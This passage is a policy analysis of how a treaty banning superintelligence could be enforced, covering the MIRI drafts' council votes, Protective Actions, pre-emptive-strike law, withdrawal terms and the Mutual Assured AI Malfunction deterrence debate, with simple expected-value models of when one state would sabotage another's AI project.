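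Six days is very fast by the standards of arms control, but 100,000 H100s could do about 26 times the permitted amount of training in that time. According to If Anyone Builds It, the five-day deadline may have to be even shorter. A could save most of the week by asking for an inspection on Monday, since Article X doesn't require A to wait for B's explanation. But neither draft sets a deadline for the council's vote, so members who wanted to protect B could delay it by repeatedly asking for more information.

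In the book draft, A needs eight of the fifteen votes on the treaty's council to get the inspection. The permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto, so B cannot block the inspection alone, even if B is the United States or China. A majority can also find that B broke the treaty and then require extra monitoring, order B to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the drafts' term for sabotage, seizure or strikes to stop prohibited AI work. The treaty's council cannot make a great power obey these orders, but a formal finding would help A persuade other governments to impose sanctions.

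Suppose the United States and China have adopted the November draft and are the council's only two members. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, and Article X separately requires it for challenge inspections. Nothing in Articles III, X or XI prevents an accused member from voting, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. The draft does not define "proactive", so a finding that China broke the agreement may not formally need consensus, but China's vote would still be enough to prevent a majority. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could fill that role in a dispute between other countries, such as Brazil and India, but not in one between its own members.

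The United States would still have information if China used its veto. American inspectors would already be working at China's declared facilities, the technical body must give both countries everything it learns, and each country would run its own intelligence operations. Scher and colleagues designed the arrangement to give each country the assurance it needs while restricting its autonomy as little as possible. But China could still block access to an undeclared site, which is where a government would most likely put a forbidden project.

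This draft therefore has the same weakness as the commissions that Washington and Moscow set up, in which neither side could outvote the other. The book draft avoids it, but American and Chinese leaders would probably be reluctant to join a council whose elected members could send inspectors into their military data centres. A compromise could give the United States and China each a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse. New START allowed up to eighteen such inspections a year. Both MIRI drafts already cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any country, so the change would require little new text.

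China's veto also would not protect it from force, because Article XII lets a party take Protective Actions without the council's approval. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would decide what to do based on its own evidence.

### Protective Actions

Article XII is worded almost identically in both drafts. A party may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy ASI in violation of the agreement, or is about to start. The party can then use cyber sabotage, seize chip clusters, attack AI hardware militarily, and physically disable other facilities that directly enable the work. Those facilities might include a power station that supplies a data centre.

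Article II broadens the trigger by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at ASI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. An unauthorised run of that size would therefore meet the test, although DeepSeek-R1 was far from superintelligent.

The article makes force a last resort, to be used only after a party has tried other measures, normally including sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A large cluster can pass the limit within hours, so a government could claim that almost any suspected run was time-sensitive.

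A party that acts must publish a statement as soon as security permits. The party must state the action's purpose and the assets it targets, and promise to stop when specified conditions are met. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent. This computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither country has officially acknowledged the operation, so it would have broken the publication rule.

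The action must end once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or the acting party decides that the threat has passed. The party may not use the clause to take territory or resources, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims. By that standard, the attack on Iran in February 2026 would have been illegitimate, since Trump's stated aims included overthrowing the Iranian government. Article XII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says action must cease once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is over, which is an error, since no body of that name appears elsewhere in the draft.

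Other parties must not treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, or respond with reprisals or sanctions. This protection applies only if the action was necessary, proportionate and within the article's other limits. If one party bombed another's data centre, the party attacked would almost certainly argue that the bombing did not meet these conditions, and would then feel free to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards. In the book draft, eight members could find that the attacker had abused the clause. In the November draft, the United States could veto any criticism of an American attack, and China could likewise veto an inspection if it were accused.

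Most arms-control treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues write it down because they think the threat is essential to the agreement and deters better when everyone understands it, and because an explicit clause lets the parties set limits on force. According to MIRI, states that see the danger may attack anyway, and the agreement is meant to prevent this by offering them alternatives. The drafters hope the deadlines are short enough that a party would wait for the council before striking, but they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it thinks its own security requires.

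If threatened states will use force whatever the treaty says, a clause with rules on how to use it would probably reduce the damage. But the clause could also make attacks more common, because a government that would otherwise hesitate to bomb a foreign company's building could claim that other parties had approved such attacks in advance and promised not to retaliate.

### The law on pre-emptive strikes

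Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, whose wording does not cover a training run. Governments and lawyers who accept a wider right to act against an imminent attack usually trace it to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

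Breaking a ban on AI training would rarely meet this test. The drafters set their limits low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution in a treaty, but it also means a government could seldom show that a particular run was about to cause a catastrophe. Even if the run did produce a dangerous system, it might do so by accident, and the law of self-defence deals with attacks.

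Weise (2010) proposed a legal standard for striking a nuclear programme before an attack is imminent, with three strict limits. It would apply only to nuclear weapons, only a state specifically threatened by the programme could use it, and a state neglecting its own disarmament duties could not use it. Extending the standard to AI would remove much of the protection these limits provide, since Article XII treats ASI as a threat to every party and so would let any of them strike. The drafts also have no equivalent of the third limit, so a government with its own secret training run could still bomb another government's.

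Governments have been reluctant to accept preventive strikes. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981, it claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. Koplow (2016) reports that most lawyers also consider armed intervention to stop mass atrocities inconsistent with the Charter unless the Council authorises it. If stopping genocide does not justify an exception, stopping a forbidden training run probably would not either.

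The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for Article XII show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. They include UN sanctions on Iran, which the Security Council approved, and Stuxnet and the strikes of June 2025, which it did not authorise. They also include Operation Desert Fox, the Anglo-American bombing of Iraq in 1998. Britain and the United States argued that older Council resolutions covered it, but other members disputed this.

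The clause has a better legal basis against states that join the treaty, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. By ratifying Article XII, B would arguably have consented in advance. There are precedents for such consent. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" for the sole purpose of restoring the order it created. Turkey invoked it when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force. Article XII is clearer about force and forbids permanent occupation. However, the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of any action, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

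Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent. A state that never joined therefore cannot violate the training limits and isn't bound by the ban on reprisals. If parties bombed its data centre, it would have suffered an armed attack and could itself claim self-defence.

A treaty can provide that some duties continue after a member withdraws, and Article XV expressly keeps Protective Actions available against former parties. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions bound North Korea because the Security Council ordered them, and they did not involve an attack.

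Even between parties, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter duties priority over its duties under any other treaty. If a state consented in advance, an attack on it may not break the Charter's ban on force, but a government that objected at the time of the attack would argue that it had withdrawn its consent. Without valid consent, Article XII cannot make the attack lawful by declaring that it is not an act of aggression.

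The drafters could avoid most of these problems by pairing the treaty with a Security Council resolution, as the negotiators of the Iran deal did. A resolution under Chapter VII could declare unauthorised ASI development a threat to peace and authorise force against it, even in states outside the treaty. But the permanent members would probably insist on a separate decision before each attack, which would restore their veto.

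An attack would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict, which allows attacks only on military objectives. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), a commercial data centre that supports military AI may qualify in some circumstances. Buzatu wrote after Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting military targeting. A company training a forbidden chatbot might contribute nothing to any military operation, so its data centre would be harder to justify as a target. The building might also hold hospital or bank records. The drafts discourage mixing AI chips with other computers in monitored facilities, which would reduce civilian harm, but they require parties to limit such harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law is stricter and forbids an attack if the expected civilian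 harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

These objections might not stop a determined government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the ban on force with helping to prevent wars between great powers, but finds that states have applied it selectively and that aggression by powerful states and their allies has eroded it. A strike on a small country's data centre might therefore bring little punishment. It would also further weaken the ban, which the United States and China both rely on when they object to each other's use of force.

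### Striking a weak state and striking a nuclear power

A calculation shows why the threat in Article XII would be more believable against some states than others. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B's project will cause a catastrophe if A does nothing. Let e be the share of that risk a strike would remove, and r the chance that the strike leads to a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues consider a single ASI comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. If A treats the catastrophe and a nuclear war as equally bad and ignores other costs, it should strike only if p × e is greater than r. The numbers below are illustrative.

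| Target | p | e | p × e | r | Does a strike make sense for A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state without nuclear allies | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Nuclear power | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | No |
| Nuclear power | 95% | 0.5 | 47.5% | 10% | Yes |

The report argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. In this example, that chance justifies a treaty or a strike on a weak state, but not a strike on a nuclear power. If A considers extinction ten times worse than a nuclear war that many people would survive, a strike on a nuclear power makes sense too. B would therefore have to guess both how likely A thinks a catastrophe is and how A compares it with nuclear war.

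Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments that understood the danger would not build ASI. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think building ASI would simply be suicide. If a leader still disagreed, Yudkowsky and Soares would want the major powers to state very clearly that they would treat an attempt to build ASI as a threat to their lives. They doubt that this leader would take the risk.

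The threat of an attack works well if every major power agrees about the danger and only a weaker state does not. It is less convincing between the United States and China. If both governments are sure that ASI would kill everyone, neither needs the threat. If only one is sure, the threat matters, but the sceptical government must believe that its rival is convinced enough to risk nuclear war. It has reason to doubt this, because a government that merely wanted to hold back a competitor would say the same things. This is Fearon's problem of states misrepresenting their position.

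Against weaker states, restricting access to chips may be more useful than air strikes, and it carries much less risk. MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines used to make them. A coalition of the United States, China and their close partners could therefore deny new hardware to states outside the agreement, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. It could also offer them the use of its computers for permitted work if they joined. If all this failed, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyber attacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

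MIRI acknowledges that the agreement could collapse if one state rushes to build superintelligence. Other states would probably try to sabotage the effort, but if they have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work, they may leave the agreement and join the race. Against a nuclear power, they may be more likely to do this than to strike, because it carries less risk of immediate war.

Some critics think these plans rely too much on force. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. Critics replied that the world had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without an agreement to bomb suspected reactors, and that such an agreement would be inflammatory and set a bad precedent. Yudkowsky agreed that a public commitment to strike countries outside the agreement would be extraordinary, but cited the bombing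 of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also argued that ordinary diplomacy was not enough for the danger he described.

Other critics object instead that, if the book is right about the danger, no treaty would be enough, because no treaty can stop a great power from leaving. Only something like a world government could do that, and nobody expects one soon. The drafters' concession about self-protection partly supports this view. But a treaty that delayed ASI would be worth having even if it might eventually fail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that another eighty years, about as long as the world has lived with nuclear weapons, might well be enough.

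Article XII also raises a question of fairness, because in practice powerful states would use it against weaker ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. The MIRI drafts are more equal in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But under the November draft, those two could change the limits for everyone and veto any finding against themselves. A country that might become a target would therefore have good reason to prefer the book draft.

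### A draft without a force clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil, is an earlier proposal without Protective Actions. Like the later draft, it begins with a ban at 10^24 operations. It would regulate systems above 10^21 and would enter into force sixty days after the second country ratified it.

Under Article XII of the draft treaty, parties that disagree about the treaty must consult each other and seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The draft has no deadlines, no council to hear complaints and no right to a challenge inspection. Each party promises to report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the Security Council. The parties would later negotiate about independent investigations and an international agency. The draft's dispute procedure is therefore close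 to that of the Council of Europe convention, although the draft limits AI far more strictly.

The draft treaty's most useful enforcement idea is to require each party to develop and regularly test emergency plans for detecting and stopping dangerous training runs by its own companies. This fits the managerial view. If an American company exceeded the limit without permission, a tested US plan for stopping the training run would be much more useful than a Chinese airstrike.

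The plan would not help if the government itself was behind the run. The proposal would then depend on how the other parties reacted, which it does not specify. Leaving out force makes the treaty easier to sign and avoids the legal problems of MIRI's clause. But an attack would still be possible, and a frightened government would have no agreed steps to take between making a complaint and acting on its own.

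### Leaving the agreement

Article XV of the MIRI drafts lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a formula taken from older arms-control treaties. The party must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. After withdrawing, it is still open to Protective Actions if it works towards ASI, so leaving the agreement does not lawfully free it from the limits.

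The drafters had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working towards a bomb despite sanctions. But a state that wants to leave to train a larger model has no reason to spend a year dismantling the chips it needs. It would do better to keep its plans secret, or to announce its departure and start training the same day. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the limit before other governments finished their first meeting. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues suggest the parties could install switches that let them disable each other's chips, or keep important equipment in third countries. They left both measures out of the draft because they wanted to limit it to minimal deterrence.

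Finke recommends four months' notice. He imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries in which an outsider that had been far behind obtains enough chips to match them. The parties would need time to respond before the outsider could use the chips. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. This notice period is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau. Miotti proposes six months, New START required three, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

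Finke's withdrawal period protects a departing state from being overtaken by an outsider, so he assumes that the state keeps its chips. MIRI's twelve months protect the remaining states by giving them time to check that the departing state can no longer build anything dangerous. If the treaty covered every country with enough chips to matter, Finke's reason for allowing an exit would mostly disappear, and he would not include a withdrawal clause.

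Even if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to end it because of an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, though only under strict conditions. Finke thinks these conditions might be met if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. He also argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. This is a problem for MIRI's version, in which a state that withdraws openly loses all its advanced AI hardware, while one that secretly violates the treaty loses nothing unless another party finds out and responds.

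Finke relies mainly on reputation to restrain the great powers. He acknowledges that the value of a good reputation depends on whether states with advanced AI will still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. A government that expected ASI to make its trading partners unnecessary would have little reason to care what they thought. The Iran deal isn't a very encouraging precedent either. Even after the United States withdrew from it, Britain, France and Germany used its snapback clause, partly to press Iran into talks with Washington.

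## Deterrence by sabotage instead of a treaty

MIRI's drafts would give states permission to attack a forbidden AI project and try to limit how they did it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by three Americans, argues that states would attack such projects without anyone's permission. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

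### The case for expecting sabotage

Suppose state B is about to build ASI and state A is not. If B keeps control of the system, it can use it to develop weapons that A cannot match, perhaps including some that disable A's nuclear forces. If B loses control, the system threatens A as much as B. A promise from B to use ASI peacefully would not help, because nobody could hold B to it afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises.

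A lead of a few months would not normally justify sabotage. But *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. If research then sped up enough, a state could turn a short lead into one that its rival could never close. People would also supervise the systems least at this stage, which would make a loss of control more likely.

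Hendrycks and Khoja think A could sabotage B's AI development. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. In September 2025 they described security at most AI companies as lax and the supply chain for the best chips as fragile. B could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

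The paper orders A's options from least to most severe. A would start with espionage, which governments already carry out, and could go on to covert interference with training runs, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest option gives B a chance to back down and lets A find out how much pressure is enough.

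*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. The precedents it gives are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. None closely matches the situation between the United States and China. The Allies were already at war with Germany, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the attacks.

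Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that an unmanaged standoff could easily go wrong, and they propose several ways to steady it:

- Governments would tell each other which kinds of project they would disrupt and how they would escalate, and would revise these red lines through regular talks.
- They would avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.
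- They would accept checks on where advanced chips are, and inspections of data centres carried out partly by AI systems.

Deliberately staying vulnerable has a precedent in the ABM Treaty, under which each superpower agreed to leave most of its territory undefended against missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence would slow AI development in both countries, while a race would speed it up.

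### When A would attack

In a very simple model, A attacks if:

s × p × L > C

Here s is the chance that sabotage works, p is the chance that B's project would make B dominant, L is A's loss if B became dominant, and C is the harm to A from B's retaliation. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Let s = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 10. If A puts p at 0.3, an attack saves it 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 on average. That is more than C, so A attacks. If A puts p at 0.1, an attack saves it only 5 on average, so A does not attack. A attacks only if it puts p above 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.2.

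A could cross that line even if B's project didn't change. Two analysts in A's government could look at the same satellite pictures and arrive at 0.1 and 0.3, and whether A attacked would then depend on which of them its leaders believed. B might also think that 0.1 was obviously right and carry on, not knowing that A had settled on 0.3. RAND, the American research organisation, has published a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. In the model, a state similarly weighs the gains and risks it perceives when deciding whether to speed up.

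The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. Suppose p is really 0.1, but each month there is a 2 per cent chance that A's analysts wrongly put it above 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for "some years" while states moved to something more stable, so the risk matters even if the arrangement is only temporary.

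*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that threats of sabotage never settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. This is partly right if A cannot see whether B is racing. If A never attacked, B would race, and A would then have a reason to attack. But if A always attacked, B might not find racing worth the expense, and A would then have no reason to attack.

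A game like this has an equilibrium, but each side has to choose partly at random. If a race would bring B dominance half the time, B races with probability 0.4. That makes p equal to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the value at which A is indifferent between attacking and waiting. Secret races and attacks still happen occasionally in this equilibrium, so it is hardly a stable peace. If A could reliably detect a race, and B preferred not racing to racing under attack, B would not race and A would not attack.

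### Red lines and visibility

Most critics of MAIM therefore begin with what A could detect. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. B must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, A must be able to monitor the line, and A must be able to explain it to B.

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as A could react, since B might already be very close to ASI. It is also hard to tell when B has crossed the line. AI assistance to researchers increases gradually, so B could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they can make a finished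 model much more capable by training it further or connecting it to other software.

Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, make much the same complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and that radar and satellites can detect it in time to respond, whereas a country might develop AI openly and still leave its rival unable to judge how dangerous the system was. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the original paper acknowledges.

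Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI under most projections, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". If talks failed to make a line clear, one state could show another where it was with a small act of sabotage.

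These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they concern acts that the victim would notice. Americans would know that their grid had failed, even if nobody had said in advance how many blackouts would bring a nuclear response. A government may automate its AI research without any outsider noticing, so its rival would be unsure both where the line is and whether it has been crossed.

Small acts of sabotage may also be a poor way to send messages. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require B to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of failure deters by itself. But if B cannot tell who did it, or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, it does not learn which line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. To send a message, a government would have to let B know it was responsible and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

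Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because State A needs inspections to know when an attack is justified, but can obtain them only by threatening an attack it cannot yet justify. It could instead threaten something else that State B values, but State B would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

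Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but this means that a policy of sabotage threats must improve visibility enough to make up for the fear it adds. In their reply they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a discouraging example because inspectors have since lost sight of most of that programme.

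### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would succeed even if A knew where to aim. B could rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread the training across many sites. B would also keep much of what it had learned if it lost its hardware, because researchers do not need a particular building to develop algorithms, the methods by which a model learns.

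Damage to a training run may be just as temporary, since developers watch their models closely and can go back to an earlier copy. Abecassis adds that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Chips of different types, controlled by different companies, would be harder to damage all at once. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the United States and China often slowed each other's AI work through sabotage, but neither ever halted it.

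RAND's researchers are more doubtful still. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that the computing used to train the most advanced models is concentrated in far fewer places. But that concentration reflects present technology, and B can spread its computing out if it fears an attack.

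If B did harden its projects, a threat meant to avoid war could become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. This is why the paper asks states to stay vulnerable. But a company that leaves its computers open to a rival government's hackers may leave them open to criminals too, and a country that fears theft of its models would find it hard to accept weak security for the sake of stability.

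The formula above assumes that a successful attack removes the danger for good. If the attack only delays B, it helps A much less. Suppose the delay lets A catch up a little, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.25. The attack is then worth only 0.05 × 100 = 5 to A, even if it is certain to succeed, and A would not attack if it expected to lose 10 from retaliation. A would gain more from the delay by negotiating limits on both countries' projects than by waiting for B to rebuild.

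Delay also weakens the threat from B's point of view. RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman pointed out that a government loses its ASI project whether it stops the project itself or a rival destroys it. B may therefore think it has nothing to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if B carries on, because the threat could push B towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If B ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits would be smaller than those of stopping the project.

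### Escalation between nuclear powers

A would also have to survive B's response. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear power can deter the sabotage itself. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and missiles fired at an American data centre would be more provocative than that. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

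In the formula, the attacks that are least likely to start a war are also the least likely to work. The table keeps L at 100 and uses made-up values for the rest:

| Means | s | C | An attack is worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Physical attack | 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 |

With numbers like these, A would often sabotage B quietly but would use missiles only if it were almost certain that B was about to become dominant. Abecassis saw something close to this in the war games. This suggests that MAIM would lead to constant low-level sabotage, with a small but serious risk of something worse, and might not stop ASI.

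Waiting is also risky. Mazarr observes that if B finished ASI before A attacked, it could probably prevent the attack, so A would expect s to fall as B's project advanced. With C back at 10, if s is 0.5 this year but will be 0.1 next year, the dividing line for p will rise from 0.2 to 1, and an attack will no longer be worthwhile for A. A may therefore strike now, on weak evidence. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

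Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each state to be ready to strike first at any time. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on pre-emption and say that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. Their reply answers the complaint that MAIM is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence, but not the worry that a government acting first may act on a mistake.

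They add that a bid for ASI would be so threatening that a state could treat it as an act of war, and they expect international norms to change once governments understand the danger. But the law has not changed yet. A government that bombed a data centre on this theory would have an even weaker legal justification than one using the Protective Actions clause in the MIRI drafts, because the target state would not have consented to any such clause.

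In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built ASI. If so, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he sees another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps would hold.

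These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 15 per cent if each were ten points lower, and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. Even someone who finds the logic of MAIM fairly persuasive should not count on it to restrain a race.

### Resilience instead of threats

RAND's recent work recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States discourage conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient, which would also avoid disrupting US technological progress. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also monitor each other closely, keep up in AI, and protect their infrastructure by dispersing and hardening their computing.

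Mazarr's proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains complete control. He also sees no sign that either government thinks it is near such a moment. If he is right, p stays low for any one project and an attack makes little sense. Wildeford and Delaney had similar doubts in 2025, when they put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a six-month lead into one too large to close.

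The formula shows why both sides can claim to promote stability. Hardening lowers s, which gives A less reason to attack, while MAIM keeps s high, which gives B less reason to race. Hardening is the better policy if the main danger is a needless war over AI projects that would not have brought dominance. But if the main danger is ASI itself, A should fear a well-protected project, because nobody outside could stop it.

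A promise not to attack would be easy to break, and Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Such a promise could still help as part of a larger agreement. B might accept inspectors more readily if A had promised not to use their reports to choose targets, though B would want some protection in case A broke its word.

### What an agreement would add

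Hendrycks and Khoja present threats of sabotage as "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce, not as a permanent substitute for them. They say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In their view, suspicious rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. A reluctant government might also agree to negotiate if it expected sabotage otherwise.

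The threat would then push B to agree, and written terms would set out what had been agreed, much as in Syria in 2013. As with Iran, B would have to believe that accepting the terms would prevent an attack. For the limits to apply to both sides, each must also be able to threaten the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability would require each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. If only the United States could do this, China would be under pressure to accept limits that the United States could ignore.

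Agreed red lines would do the most to prevent an attack by mistake. A and B might never agree on the chance that a project will bring dominance, but they could agree on how much computing power B may gather in one place, and inspectors could measure it. Abecassis recommends red lines of this kind on advanced chip-making or large concentrations of chips, although they would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. They would also ease the circular problem he describes, because A could watch for large new data centres before B admitted any inspectors.

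An early line also leaves room for error. Suppose everyone in A's government agrees that p is at most 0.05 while B stays below a certain amount of computing. Even if the most pessimistic analyst has underestimated p by a factor of three, A has no reason to attack, because 0.15 is still below the dividing line of 0.2. A line at fully automated research might leave no such margin. A state can deter a rival without an exact line, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but an agreed line that both sides can check is much safer than a vague one when p is uncertain and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want to use the transparency that MAIM would bring to support earlier lines with wider safety margins.

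Advance notice of large training runs and new data centres would remove many innocent causes of alarm. If notice and inspections cut the monthly chance of a false alarm from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years would fall from about 70 per cent to about 11 per cent. B would also have to say when it planned to let AI systems take over a new part of its research, because satellites could not detect this.

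A could also promise to make a formal complaint and wait a few days before any sabotage. The delay would give B time to protect its project, but if that lowered s only from 0.5 to 0.4, the dividing line for p would rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. A would lose little, and B would have a chance to show that A's analysts were wrong. A would lose much more if B needed only those few days to finish. For this reason too, the agreed line would have to be far from ASI.

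The two sides would also need a way to stand down. A would have to know that B had stopped its project, and B would have to know that the sabotage would end. The agreement could say which chips B must switch off, who would check them, and when A must withdraw its threats and restore any trade it had cut off. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to give way if China limited its own AI development in return. A one-sided halt would look like surrender, and B would suspect that A only wanted the lead for itself.

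According to Delaney, sound verification would help such an agreement last, because without it each side would feel pressure to break the limits before the other did. Verification would have to focus on hardware, because inspectors could confirm that a side had switched off its chips and return to check again, but they could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

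## Checks and penalties built into chips and AI systems

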